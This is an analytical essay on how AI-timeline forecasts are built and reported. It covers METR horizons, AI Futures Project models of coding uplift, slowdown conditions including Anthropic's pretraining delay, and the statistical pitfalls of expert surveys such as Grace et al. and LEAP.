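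The experts may have expected progress to stall. The two medians may also come from different people, and some panelists may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to certify an eight-hour result. In any of these cases, it is a mistake to read the experts' 2030 forecast as an extrapolation of METR's trend. If GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon is measured at 50% success and its 80% horizon is five to ten times shorter, it can already complete tasks of four to eight hours at 80%, which is at most one doubling short of eight hours.

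### How long a task must an Automated Coder handle?

The AI Futures Project originally based its forecast for the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers, on the time horizon its forecasters thought such an AI would need. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one. The project attributes the faster doubling partly to the switch to METR's version 1.1 task suite, on which the trend was steeper.

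A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters, using a starting 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, 167 working hours per month, and a constant doubling time.

| 80% horizon required for AC | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 66 months | 48 months |
| 1 working year | 57 months | 42 months |

Together, the two changes shorten the wait by two years, and about three quarters of that comes from the change in doubling time. In the group's full forecasts, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. He changed his mind about what a one-year horizon would mean in practice, which would have brought the AC date forward even if the trend had stayed the same.

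The full model gives earlier dates than the table mainly because it lets the doublings speed up. One argument for this is that an AI able to do anything a person can do would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never gets there. If each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, and the current one takes T months, then

months for n doublings = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

The bottom right cell of the table corresponds to 10.4 doublings with T = 4. If d is 0.9, those doublings take 27 months instead of 42, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If d is 1.05, so that each doubling takes slightly longer than the last, they take 53 months. It is hard to tell these values of d apart using past data. According to METR's January note, the corresponding setting in the AI Futures Model can move the date of AC anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

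The group shares this concern. It also isn't sure which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. It therefore added two other anchors in its mid-2026 update. One is revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, and the group trusts this anchor most.

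Kokotajlo got nearly the same AC date from all three anchors, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for each. The group acknowledges that its forecasters could have been subconsciously drawn to values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

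### Extrapolating uplift instead

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group's simplest model tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially:

months to AC = T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at AC and T is the doubling time of the excess. Kokotajlo's median estimates in mid-2026 were u = 2, U = 20 and T = 5 months. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts AC in the spring of 2028.

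| Uplift now | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift at AC | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | 21 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | 25 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | 15 |
| 4× | 5 months | 20× | 13 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | 20× | 33 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 20× | 44 |

The forecast date depends far more on present uplift than on the uplift required at AC, which nobody can measure yet. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the forecast date by only four months. An engineer would barely notice present uplift rising from 1.04 to 1.2, but that change makes the excess over 1 five times larger and brings the date forward by 11 months.

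The evidence on present uplift spans almost the whole range in that table. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026, the geometric mean of employees' own estimates was 4. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7 by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for all the labor in AI research. The figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgment somewhere in the middle.

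The growth rate also comes from the surveys. Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 1.25, and seven months later they estimated it at 4. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's usual trend, arrived in that period, and correcting for it lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

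Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always inflate the uplift's excess over 1 by the same factor, the error affects the level but not the doubling time. It would then make sense to take the growth rate from the surveys and the level from METR's study. An uplift of 1.2 with a 3.5-month doubling time gives 23 months, close to Kokotajlo's 21, though neither input matches Kokotajlo's. This result assumes that the two groups of engineers are comparable and that the employees' bias did not grow with enthusiasm for AI.

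A more recent figure, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates the pace of capability progress but is easy to mistake for a measurement of uplift. METR published the assessment in November, based on unusually deep access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

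The assessment is about the overall pace of progress. Faster coding doesn't give researchers more chips for their experiments, so overall progress should speed up by less than coding does. Some of the measured speedup also had other causes. A forecaster who put METR's factor of two into the uplift formula would get Kokotajlo's 21 months, but by coincidence.

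## What is the rest of the world assumed to do in the meantime?

The trends in task length and coding uplift will continue only if AI companies keep buying chips and training larger models. A war, a financial crash or a new law could prevent that, or the companies could choose to slow down. Some forecasters estimate how likely such events are and predict a later date to account for them. Others assume none of them will happen, which usually gives an earlier date.

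### A 30% chance of a slowdown

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will deliberately slow AI development. The forecaster gives some milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 if nobody does, and a 10% chance if somebody does. The earlier formula for conditional forecasts weights the two cases by their probabilities, with C now the condition that nobody slows AI development. The overall chance by 2032 is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. The table adds two later years.

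| Milestone arrives by | If there is no slowdown | If there is a slowdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2035 | 64% | 18% | 50% |
| 2040 | 78% | 40% | 67% |

This forecaster could honestly publish a median date of 2032 with the condition or 2035 without it. If two people published those dates without mentioning a condition, readers would think they disagreed about AI.

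If the milestone can't arrive when the condition fails, the last term of the formula is zero, and the unconditional median is the date at which the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / P(C). With a 70% chance of no slowdown, that threshold is 71%, which the conditional curve of the forecaster in the table would reach between 2037 and 2038. If P(C) is below one half, the forecaster has no unconditional median date.

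### Disruptions, catastrophes and persisting trends

AI Impacts asked the HLMI group in its survey to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". It isn't clear whether a law against very large training runs would count as a major disruption, since it wouldn't affect most of science. One respondent could ignore the possibility of such a law, while another could forecast a later date because of it. The published results also don't include a probability of disruption, so nobody can convert the 2047 date into an unconditional one.

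A looser version of the same condition is that no catastrophe comes first. This assumption matters more for distant dates. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends AI research were half a percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total risk from 2026 would be about 2% by 2030, 10% by 2047 and 36% by 2116. Forecasters could ignore a yearly risk of that size when dating the Automated Coder, but not when dating full automation of labor.

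In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the probability of events that could derail AI development instead of setting them aside. They forecast whether AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will be deployed at scale by 2043. Their forecast is the product of ten probabilities, five of which concern such events.

| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it |
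|---|---|
| Regulation by people | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI, such as an advanced system warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |

The probabilities of avoiding each of the five derailments multiply to 38%. Most of the pessimism comes from the technical and industrial steps, which multiply to about 1.1% before the derailments reduce the forecast to its final 0.4%. But the derailments alone would reduce a 50% forecast to 19%.

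In these estimates, the combined chance of avoiding derailment by war, pandemic or depression, which a "no catastrophe" clause would cover, is 60%. The combined chance of avoiding derailment by the two kinds of deliberate delay is 63%. A forecaster with these views who mentioned only catastrophes would leave out nearly half of the problem.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect the odds of both regulation and war to rise if transformative AI looks close, because people will fear for their jobs and governments for their security. A forecast therefore can't treat these risks as independent of AI progress. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, which reaches the milestone by 2032 unless there is a deliberate slowdown, or a slow path, which doesn't reach it by then in any case. The chance of a slowdown is 45% on the fast path and 15% on the slow one, or 30% overall. The probability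 that the milestone arrives by 2032 is then 0.5 × 0.55, or 27.5%. Multiplying the 50% chance of a fast path by the overall 70% chance of no slowdown would give 35%, which is too high.

The example also shows that "if nobody slows AI down" has two meanings. A forecaster can imagine removing the slowdown from every possible future, which gives the milestone a 50% chance by 2032. Or the forecaster can consider only the futures in which no slowdown happens, which gives 27.5 / 70, or 39%. The chance is lower because in many of those futures nobody slowed AI down because it wasn't advancing fast enough to alarm anyone. The correct input to the formula is 39%, but a model of technical progress produces the 50%, so readers who combine that with a probability of political action will get dates that are somewhat too early.

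Sarma and colleagues state openly that their RAND review largely assumes current trends in investment, scaling and improvement will persist, "even if at varying rates". They say a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could end those trends, but they don't develop that scenario in detail.

Forecasters who assume there will be no technical plateau have assumed part of the answer, because much of the disagreement about AGI forecasts is over whether current methods will stop improving. Assuming that banks will keep lending only sets aside a question about finance, so a technical plateau and a credit crunch don't belong on the same list.

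### What were the AI Futures Project's dates for?

Even people who forecast together may assume different things about the rest of the world. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about whether it was forecasting the real world or a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. The group decided that its future dates would assume the fastest technically feasible pace, which it considered more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of slowdowns of various sizes.

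*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gave Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder as 2030 and Lifland's as mid-2032. Both forecasters presented these as all-things-considered views. Readers have to infer what that covers, and could reasonably take it to include politics as well as technology.

The reasons they gave were nearly all technical, though. Lifland moved the model's date later than late 2030 mainly because the model might have unknown flaws and a shortage of training data might hold AI back. Kokotajlo added a year to the model's date after weighing the reliability of METR's trend, the possible limits of current methods and revenue growth. So their medians probably wouldn't have been much earlier under the new condition.

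The tails of the two forecasts are harder to interpret. Lifland put the 90% date at 2085, and Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Those numbers would include the chance of a lasting ban or a major war, if the forecasters considered such events.

The clarification also makes forecasts harder to compare over time. In the example above, adopting the condition would by itself move the forecaster's median from 2035 to 2032. The group's dates moved slightly earlier in the same update that announced the clarification. Any member who had previously allowed for slowdowns could have contributed to that shift without learning anything new about AI.

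The group's newest forecast has slightly different wording. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A war over Taiwan wouldn't be a deliberate slowdown of AI, so this forecast seems to include the possibility of one. The mid-2026 wording seems to exclude it, since losing chip factories in a war would keep AI below its feasible pace.

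These forecasters also hope for the slowdown that their forecast leaves out. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. That date is a target for a later and more powerful kind of AI, so it doesn't replace the 2027 date, which is a forecast of what happens without a slowdown.

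### From 2050 to about 2057

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, conditional on it arriving before 2100. This condition excludes only futures without AGI this century, so a panelist who expects a war or a law to delay AGI by ten years should include that delay in their forecast.

The rule for a milestone that can't arrive if the condition fails gives the same unconditional median as before, about 2057. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, the unconditional median is the date when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That date is about halfway between the panel's 50% date of 2050 and its 75% date of 2065.

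The condition affects late dates on the curve more than early ones. Removing it moves the date by which AGI has a 25% chance from 2039 to about 2042. The 75% date moves from 2065 to the point at which the conditional curve reaches 94%. The institute's post gives no date for that point, but it is probably about two decades later. The condition therefore matters mainly to planners who want to know how late AGI might come, and those who care about the earliest plausible date can almost ignore it.

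Assuming that probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065 makes little difference, since a smooth curve through the panel's three dates also gives 2056 or 2057.

Combining two separate medians, the 80% and the 2050, can cause a much larger error. Suppose a panel of three gives the following answers:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median date if it comes | Unconditional median date |
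|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2050 | About 2052 |
| B | 80% | 2040 | About 2044 |
| C | 40% | 2070 | None this century |

The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, just as in LEAP, but the median unconditional date is 2052. If A and C swapped their dates, the panel's medians would stay the same, but the median unconditional date would be about 2072. The institute could remove this error by converting each panelist's answers to an unconditional date before taking the median.

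The superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance. If their curve has the same shape as the experts', the conversion moves their median from 2047 to around 2053.

### Has the slowdown already begun?

Until recently, forecasters could treat a deliberate slowdown as hypothetical. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but described steps that Anthropic had already taken. The most concrete, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), was to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality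 of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic is therefore no longer developing AI as fast as technically feasible, but the effect on forecast dates is probably small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thought this slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can still find better methods and use them when training starts.

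Lifland also estimated the effect of a waiting period, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that legislation start with 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
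| 60- to 90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer period generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement to a model. All of the estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they come from a forecasting model that had predicted recent events poorly. According to Lifland and colleagues, even the most aggressive version of their August forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speedup that they inferred from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. The group also favors a much longer slowdown, so it has a reason to stress how little the present measures achieve. Still, the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten for the six-week delay to matter to a date given only to the nearest year.

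Government limits could matter more, depending on what they restrict. Amodei proposes that the government be able to block both commercial releases and the training or internal use of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk. A block on commercial releases would delay LEAP's AGI, possibly by years, but have little direct effect on the Automated Coder, which doesn't have to be on sale. A block on training would delay both. A forecaster who assumes "no government intervention" should therefore say whether that also rules out limits on release.

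At the beginning of December 2026, "no slowdown" is literally false, but "no substantial slowdown" still holds. How long it will hold is a political question that evidence about benchmarks or computing power can only partly settle. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the most important milestones in the next few years. A long pause, if one comes, would probably have to start before then, and it could delay those milestones by more years than all the technical disagreements between Kokotajlo and Lifland account for.

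### Planners and everyone else

People who can affect the pace of AI need forecasts that are conditional on what they do. *AI Scenarios 2030*, five scenarios from the British government's science office (GO-Science), leaves out UK government policy interventions so that officials can use the scenarios to test policies. If the scenarios already included a policy, officials testing it would count its effect twice.

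This mistake could lead to bad policy. An official might read the 2035 median from the first example, decide there is plenty of time, and drop a plan to slow AI down. But the median was 2035 only because the forecaster thought somebody might carry out such a plan. Without any slowdown, it was 2032. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that telling decision-makers an event has a 20% chance doesn't help them judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend that forecasters ask how dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

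A student choosing a profession or a pension fund planning for the 2030s, by contrast, needs the unconditional date, because neither can decide whether governments will restrict AI and both will be affected by the outcome. A conditional forecast gives them that date only if they supply their own probability of a slowdown. With the curves in the first example, a 10% probability gives a median of about 2033, and a 50% probability gives one between 2037 and 2038.

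The AI Futures Project can reasonably leave this estimate to others. Its members study AI development and have no obvious advantage in predicting legislation, and including a guess about politics in the date would make their technical views harder to see. But people who repeat a date tend to drop its conditions. The November post by Lifland and colleagues mentions the slowdown condition in its opening paragraphs, but its headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves it out.

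## Which number is reported as the forecast?

A headline date usually leaves out the forecast's conditions and reduces the forecaster's whole probability distribution to one figure. The common choices for that figure can be years apart, even for one person's forecast on a single day.

### Several dates from one forecaster

In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder (AC) a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Half of the probability falls in the first six and a half years, and the next 40% is spread over more than fifty. Forecasts of when a technology will arrive often have this lopsided shape, because the event can't happen before today and has no latest possible date.

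A lognormal curve, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, gives a feel for the effect. If it starts at the beginning of 2026 and passes through Lifland's 10% and 50% dates, its spread σ is 1.14, and

most likely wait = median wait × e^(−σ²)

average wait = median wait × e^(σ²/2)

| Statistic | Wait from January 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mode (most likely) | 1.8 years | Late 2027 |
| Median | 6.5 years | Mid-2032 |
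| Mean (average) | 12.5 years | Mid-2038 |

All three dates describe the same belief. The mode is the easiest to misread. On this curve, 2027 is the most likely year for AC to arrive, but that year has only a 10% chance, and there is an 85% chance that AC won't have arrived by the end of it. Lifland's actual distribution has a longer tail than this lognormal, so its mean would be even later.

Forecasters who use a model have two more numbers to choose from. They can report the date from a single run with every input set to its median, or the median date from thousands of runs, each with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The AI Futures Project reports both and warns that they sometimes differ significantly.

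Suppose a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of arriving within four years. A single run on median inputs has both breakthroughs arriving in four years, so it forecasts the milestone for then. But the chance that both have arrived by then is only 25%. If a breakthrough that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each year, the median of many runs is about seven years. If either breakthrough were enough on its own, that median would be two years, but a single run on median inputs would still give four.

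Finally, forecasters can adjust the model's date for factors they think the model leaves out. The group calls the result an all-things-considered forecast. In January 2026, Lifland's date for AC was about a year and a half later than the model's. Lifland's date for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier, because the model doesn't include what AI could do for chip-making and the wider economy. The gap between the two milestones was therefore about five and a half years in the model and two and a half in Lifland's forecast.

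Judgment can also make a forecast less confident. In the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%.

### The delay that newspapers reported

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The forecasters' modal (single most likely) year was 2027, but their medians were later. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024.

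At the end of December 2025 the group released a new model with later dates. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project then published a list of mistakes in the press coverage. According to the list, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had all compared the old mode with the new model's output on median inputs, and had treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's when they came from Lifland's inputs. The Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

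The delay is smaller when measured from the earlier median than from 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years, and starting from 2027 adds a year. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to January 2035, or about three and a half years, but a reader who started from 2027 would get seven and a half.

The publications were right that the dates had moved later. The group also admitted that the comparison was hard to get right, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently. In a comment under the post, one of the AI Futures Project forecasters reported writing to every publication and getting only one reply, which denied that anything was wrong.

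Slower AI progress explains little of the change, although the word "delay" also suggests a slowdown. With Lifland's inputs, the model's date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than AC, moved five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project traced about two of those years to a smaller assumed boost from AI that helps with research. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. Slower assumed growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year came from revised estimates of the inputs, and only about 0.6 years of that reflected time horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected.

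Lifland had never fully believed the old model. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while one version of the model gave December 2028. People who followed Lifland's judgment therefore saw a smaller change in the forecast than people who followed the model.

In April 2026, three months after the headlines, the AI Futures Project moved its median forecasts for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, which reversed more than half of the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast.

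### Averaging people who disagree

In a survey, each respondent has a separate curve, and researchers have to combine hundreds of them to get a single date. Grace and colleagues did this by averaging their respondents' fitted gamma curves at each year.

Suppose three experts put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35%, and the median, which is the middle expert's estimate, is 10%. The mean is the right figure for someone who trusts each expert equally. Taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability gives about 27%.

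By 2060 the same experts might say 10%, 90% and 95%, giving a mean of 65% and a median of 90%. A mean curve tends to start higher and finish lower than a median curve, because a few dissenters pull it away from the majority view. Adamczewski found this crossover in all six survey questions that the reanalysis plotted.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work. On the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the mean number of years until a 50% chance was about 784,000, because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" and Grace and colleagues entered such answers as 100 million years. That choice had little effect on their own method, which averages probabilities, since a curve that stays near zero for the next few centuries adds about the same to the average over that period whatever happens afterward.

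Adamczewski also objected to the gamma curve because it has two adjustable parameters and so generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, took medians instead of means, and pooled the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with those about FAOL, giving the two questions equal weight.

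| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL median in the table is 2110, while the paper by Grace and colleagues has 2116. Adamczewski got the earlier date by rerunning their method with new code, so differences of a few years that far in the future mean very little.

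Nearly all of the move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling in the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). When Adamczewski kept the two questions separate, the new settings gave median years very similar to the published ones.

Taking medians had the largest effect on the late end of the curve. The pooled 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the original 80% date for either question. Pooling the two groups by averaging would give a date between 2110 and 2843, so the earlier date must come from the switch to medians. The flexible curves hardly changed the total, despite the problems with the gamma fits.

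Adamczewski had high confidence that the flexible curves were an improvement, moderate confidence in the pooling and very low confidence in the medians. Adamczewski used medians mostly for convenience, because the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same result. The flexible curves have the strongest statistical case but matter least, and anyone who cites 2073 is relying mainly on a judgment about what two questions meant.

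A merged curve also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. The narrow band around the curve in the published chart shows how precisely the survey measured the average. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of opinion, but it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much.

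AI Impacts recommended the new report and its open code in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and it plans to use the code for future rounds. If it also adopts Adamczewski's settings, the headline date could move from 2047 to 2073 even if every respondent gave the same answers as before. Anyone can check this by using the open code to run the old answers through the new method.

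### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Grace and colleagues asked every timing question in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. A respondent with a consistent probability distribution should give matching answers in either format, but the two groups' answers differed widely.

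The group that named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the group that gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The raw answers also differ by a factor of two. In Adamczewski's tables, the typical respondent who named years put a 10% chance 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away, compared with 10 and 40 years for the typical respondent who gave probabilities.

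The effect also appears for less remote and abstract events, such as AI becoming able to do a retail salesperson's job. About 85% of the people who named years expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043. Of the people who gave probabilities, only about half put the chance by 2043 at 50% or higher.

The published 2047 gives both groups equal weight, so it lies between two answers that are 17 years apart. Grace and colleagues wrote that "we do not know if one framing is more accurate than the other", and nobody has settled the question since. People who see "10 years" and "20 years" may take them as a hint about the plausible range, or may be reluctant to give high probabilities to anything unfamiliar. But the people asked to name years could just as well have underestimated how long things take. The two earlier surveys also had a gap in the same direction, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

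In a third approach, included in the journal version, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, then extended that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for the combined HLMI question and 93 for FAOL. The projection ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time, so it isn't a forecast of HLMI, but it does suggest that the FAOL answers are the outliers.

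These gaps make survey dates hard to compare. A survey in which everybody names years and one in which everybody gives probabilities could differ by 17 years just because of the question format. If a later survey used only the first format and reported 2040, the forecast would seem to have moved seven years earlier, from 2047, even though the same group had already given 2040 in 2023.

### A share of panelists published as a probability

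Asking about other people's answers adds another complication. LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days and weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

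The panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out why it matters and raised it with the institute.

Here is a version of titotal's example. An expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of panelists to recognize it. If it doesn't, 20% will pick "rapid" anyway. The share to expect is

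0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

So this expert should answer 36%. Working backward from the published figure of 23% is harder, because the same answer can reflect very different beliefs. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. An expert who expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened, and nobody to choose it otherwise, would also answer 23% but believe it had a 38% chance.

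The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, as it did in LEAP, the best answer is 36%. If the penalty grew in proportion to the error, the best answer would be the median of the possible shares, 20%.

Probably few panelists did any of this. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread the question. The report described the question in two ways, both wrong. The main text treated the figure as the chance of rapid progress, and a footnote treated it as the chance that panelists would choose "rapid". titotal concluded that nobody can know which question the panelists thought they were answering.

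Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already very optimistic. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, while the Metaculus median for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Skeptics had no lower scenario to choose. They could still pick "slow" as the "best match", but the 28% then includes people who expect much less than the scenario describes.

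The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It still defended the question itself. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can score a forecast of the panel's vote. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the method is useful for stubborn panelists, since someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still honestly predict what their peers will say. Karger thought the error did not greatly affect the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence.

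titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands, and that some questions need to be scorable, but wanted the institute to ask directly for the probability as well. That seems right. The predicted share may turn out to be a good forecast of the panel's vote. It still can't go next to another survey's probability of fast progress, which is exactly where a reader looking for "what experts think" would put it.

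### When people gave their answers

Grace and colleagues collected their survey answers in October 2023. A journal published them two years later, and some coverage treated them as new. Two months later the AI Futures Project still used 2047 and 2116 as its examples of expert opinion, though it mentioned that the survey was from 2023.

Expert opinion can change a lot in little more than a year. The combined date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The average date for the 32 narrower tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved by only one year. Respondents' dates for HLMI seem to depend more on their general impression of AI than on specific capabilities it has gained.

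None of the newer surveys repeats the 2023 questions with a similar group of researchers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had made forecasts for 2025 gave a median of 2030 for HLMI. That is 17 years earlier than Grace and colleagues' figure, but the definition, the method of combining forecasts and the respondents all differ. Here HLMI means outperforming humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes plumbing and surgery. The group's figures are medians of each person's median, not points on an averaged curve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals, three quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

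Epoch AI also notes that 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040. This doesn't mean that the group gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2040, since a respondent who put the chance at 55% would count toward the 90% just as much as one who was certain.

Fair comparisons over time are becoming possible within LEAP. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute for the first time repeated a question from summer 2025, so forecasters answered the same wording with newer information.

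## How much disagreement remains once the assumptions are matched?

In a written dialogue in 2023, Habryka asked three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on AI forecasting when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, gave 40. All three forecast the same milestone, gave the same statistic and had the same public evidence, so differences in those can't explain the 36-year gap between the shortest and longest forecasts.

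### Where 4, 13 and 40 years came from

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's compute-based model, but Kokotajlo thought the milestone needed a few factors of ten less training compute than Cotra did. If "a few" means three, effective compute would grow by that much in about 3 years at 10.7-fold a year, or about 5 years at 3.6-fold. That would account for a third to a little over half of the nine years between their forecasts.

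Kokotajlo's figure was lower partly because he thought developers might need to train an AI on relatively few long tasks. He suggested that 100 million tasks of a million seconds each might be enough, on top of 100 trillion very short examples. If a short example lasts about a second and compute rises in proportion to length, the long tasks take as much compute as all the short ones together, so the total only doubles. Making all 100 trillion examples a million seconds long would multiply the compute by a million.

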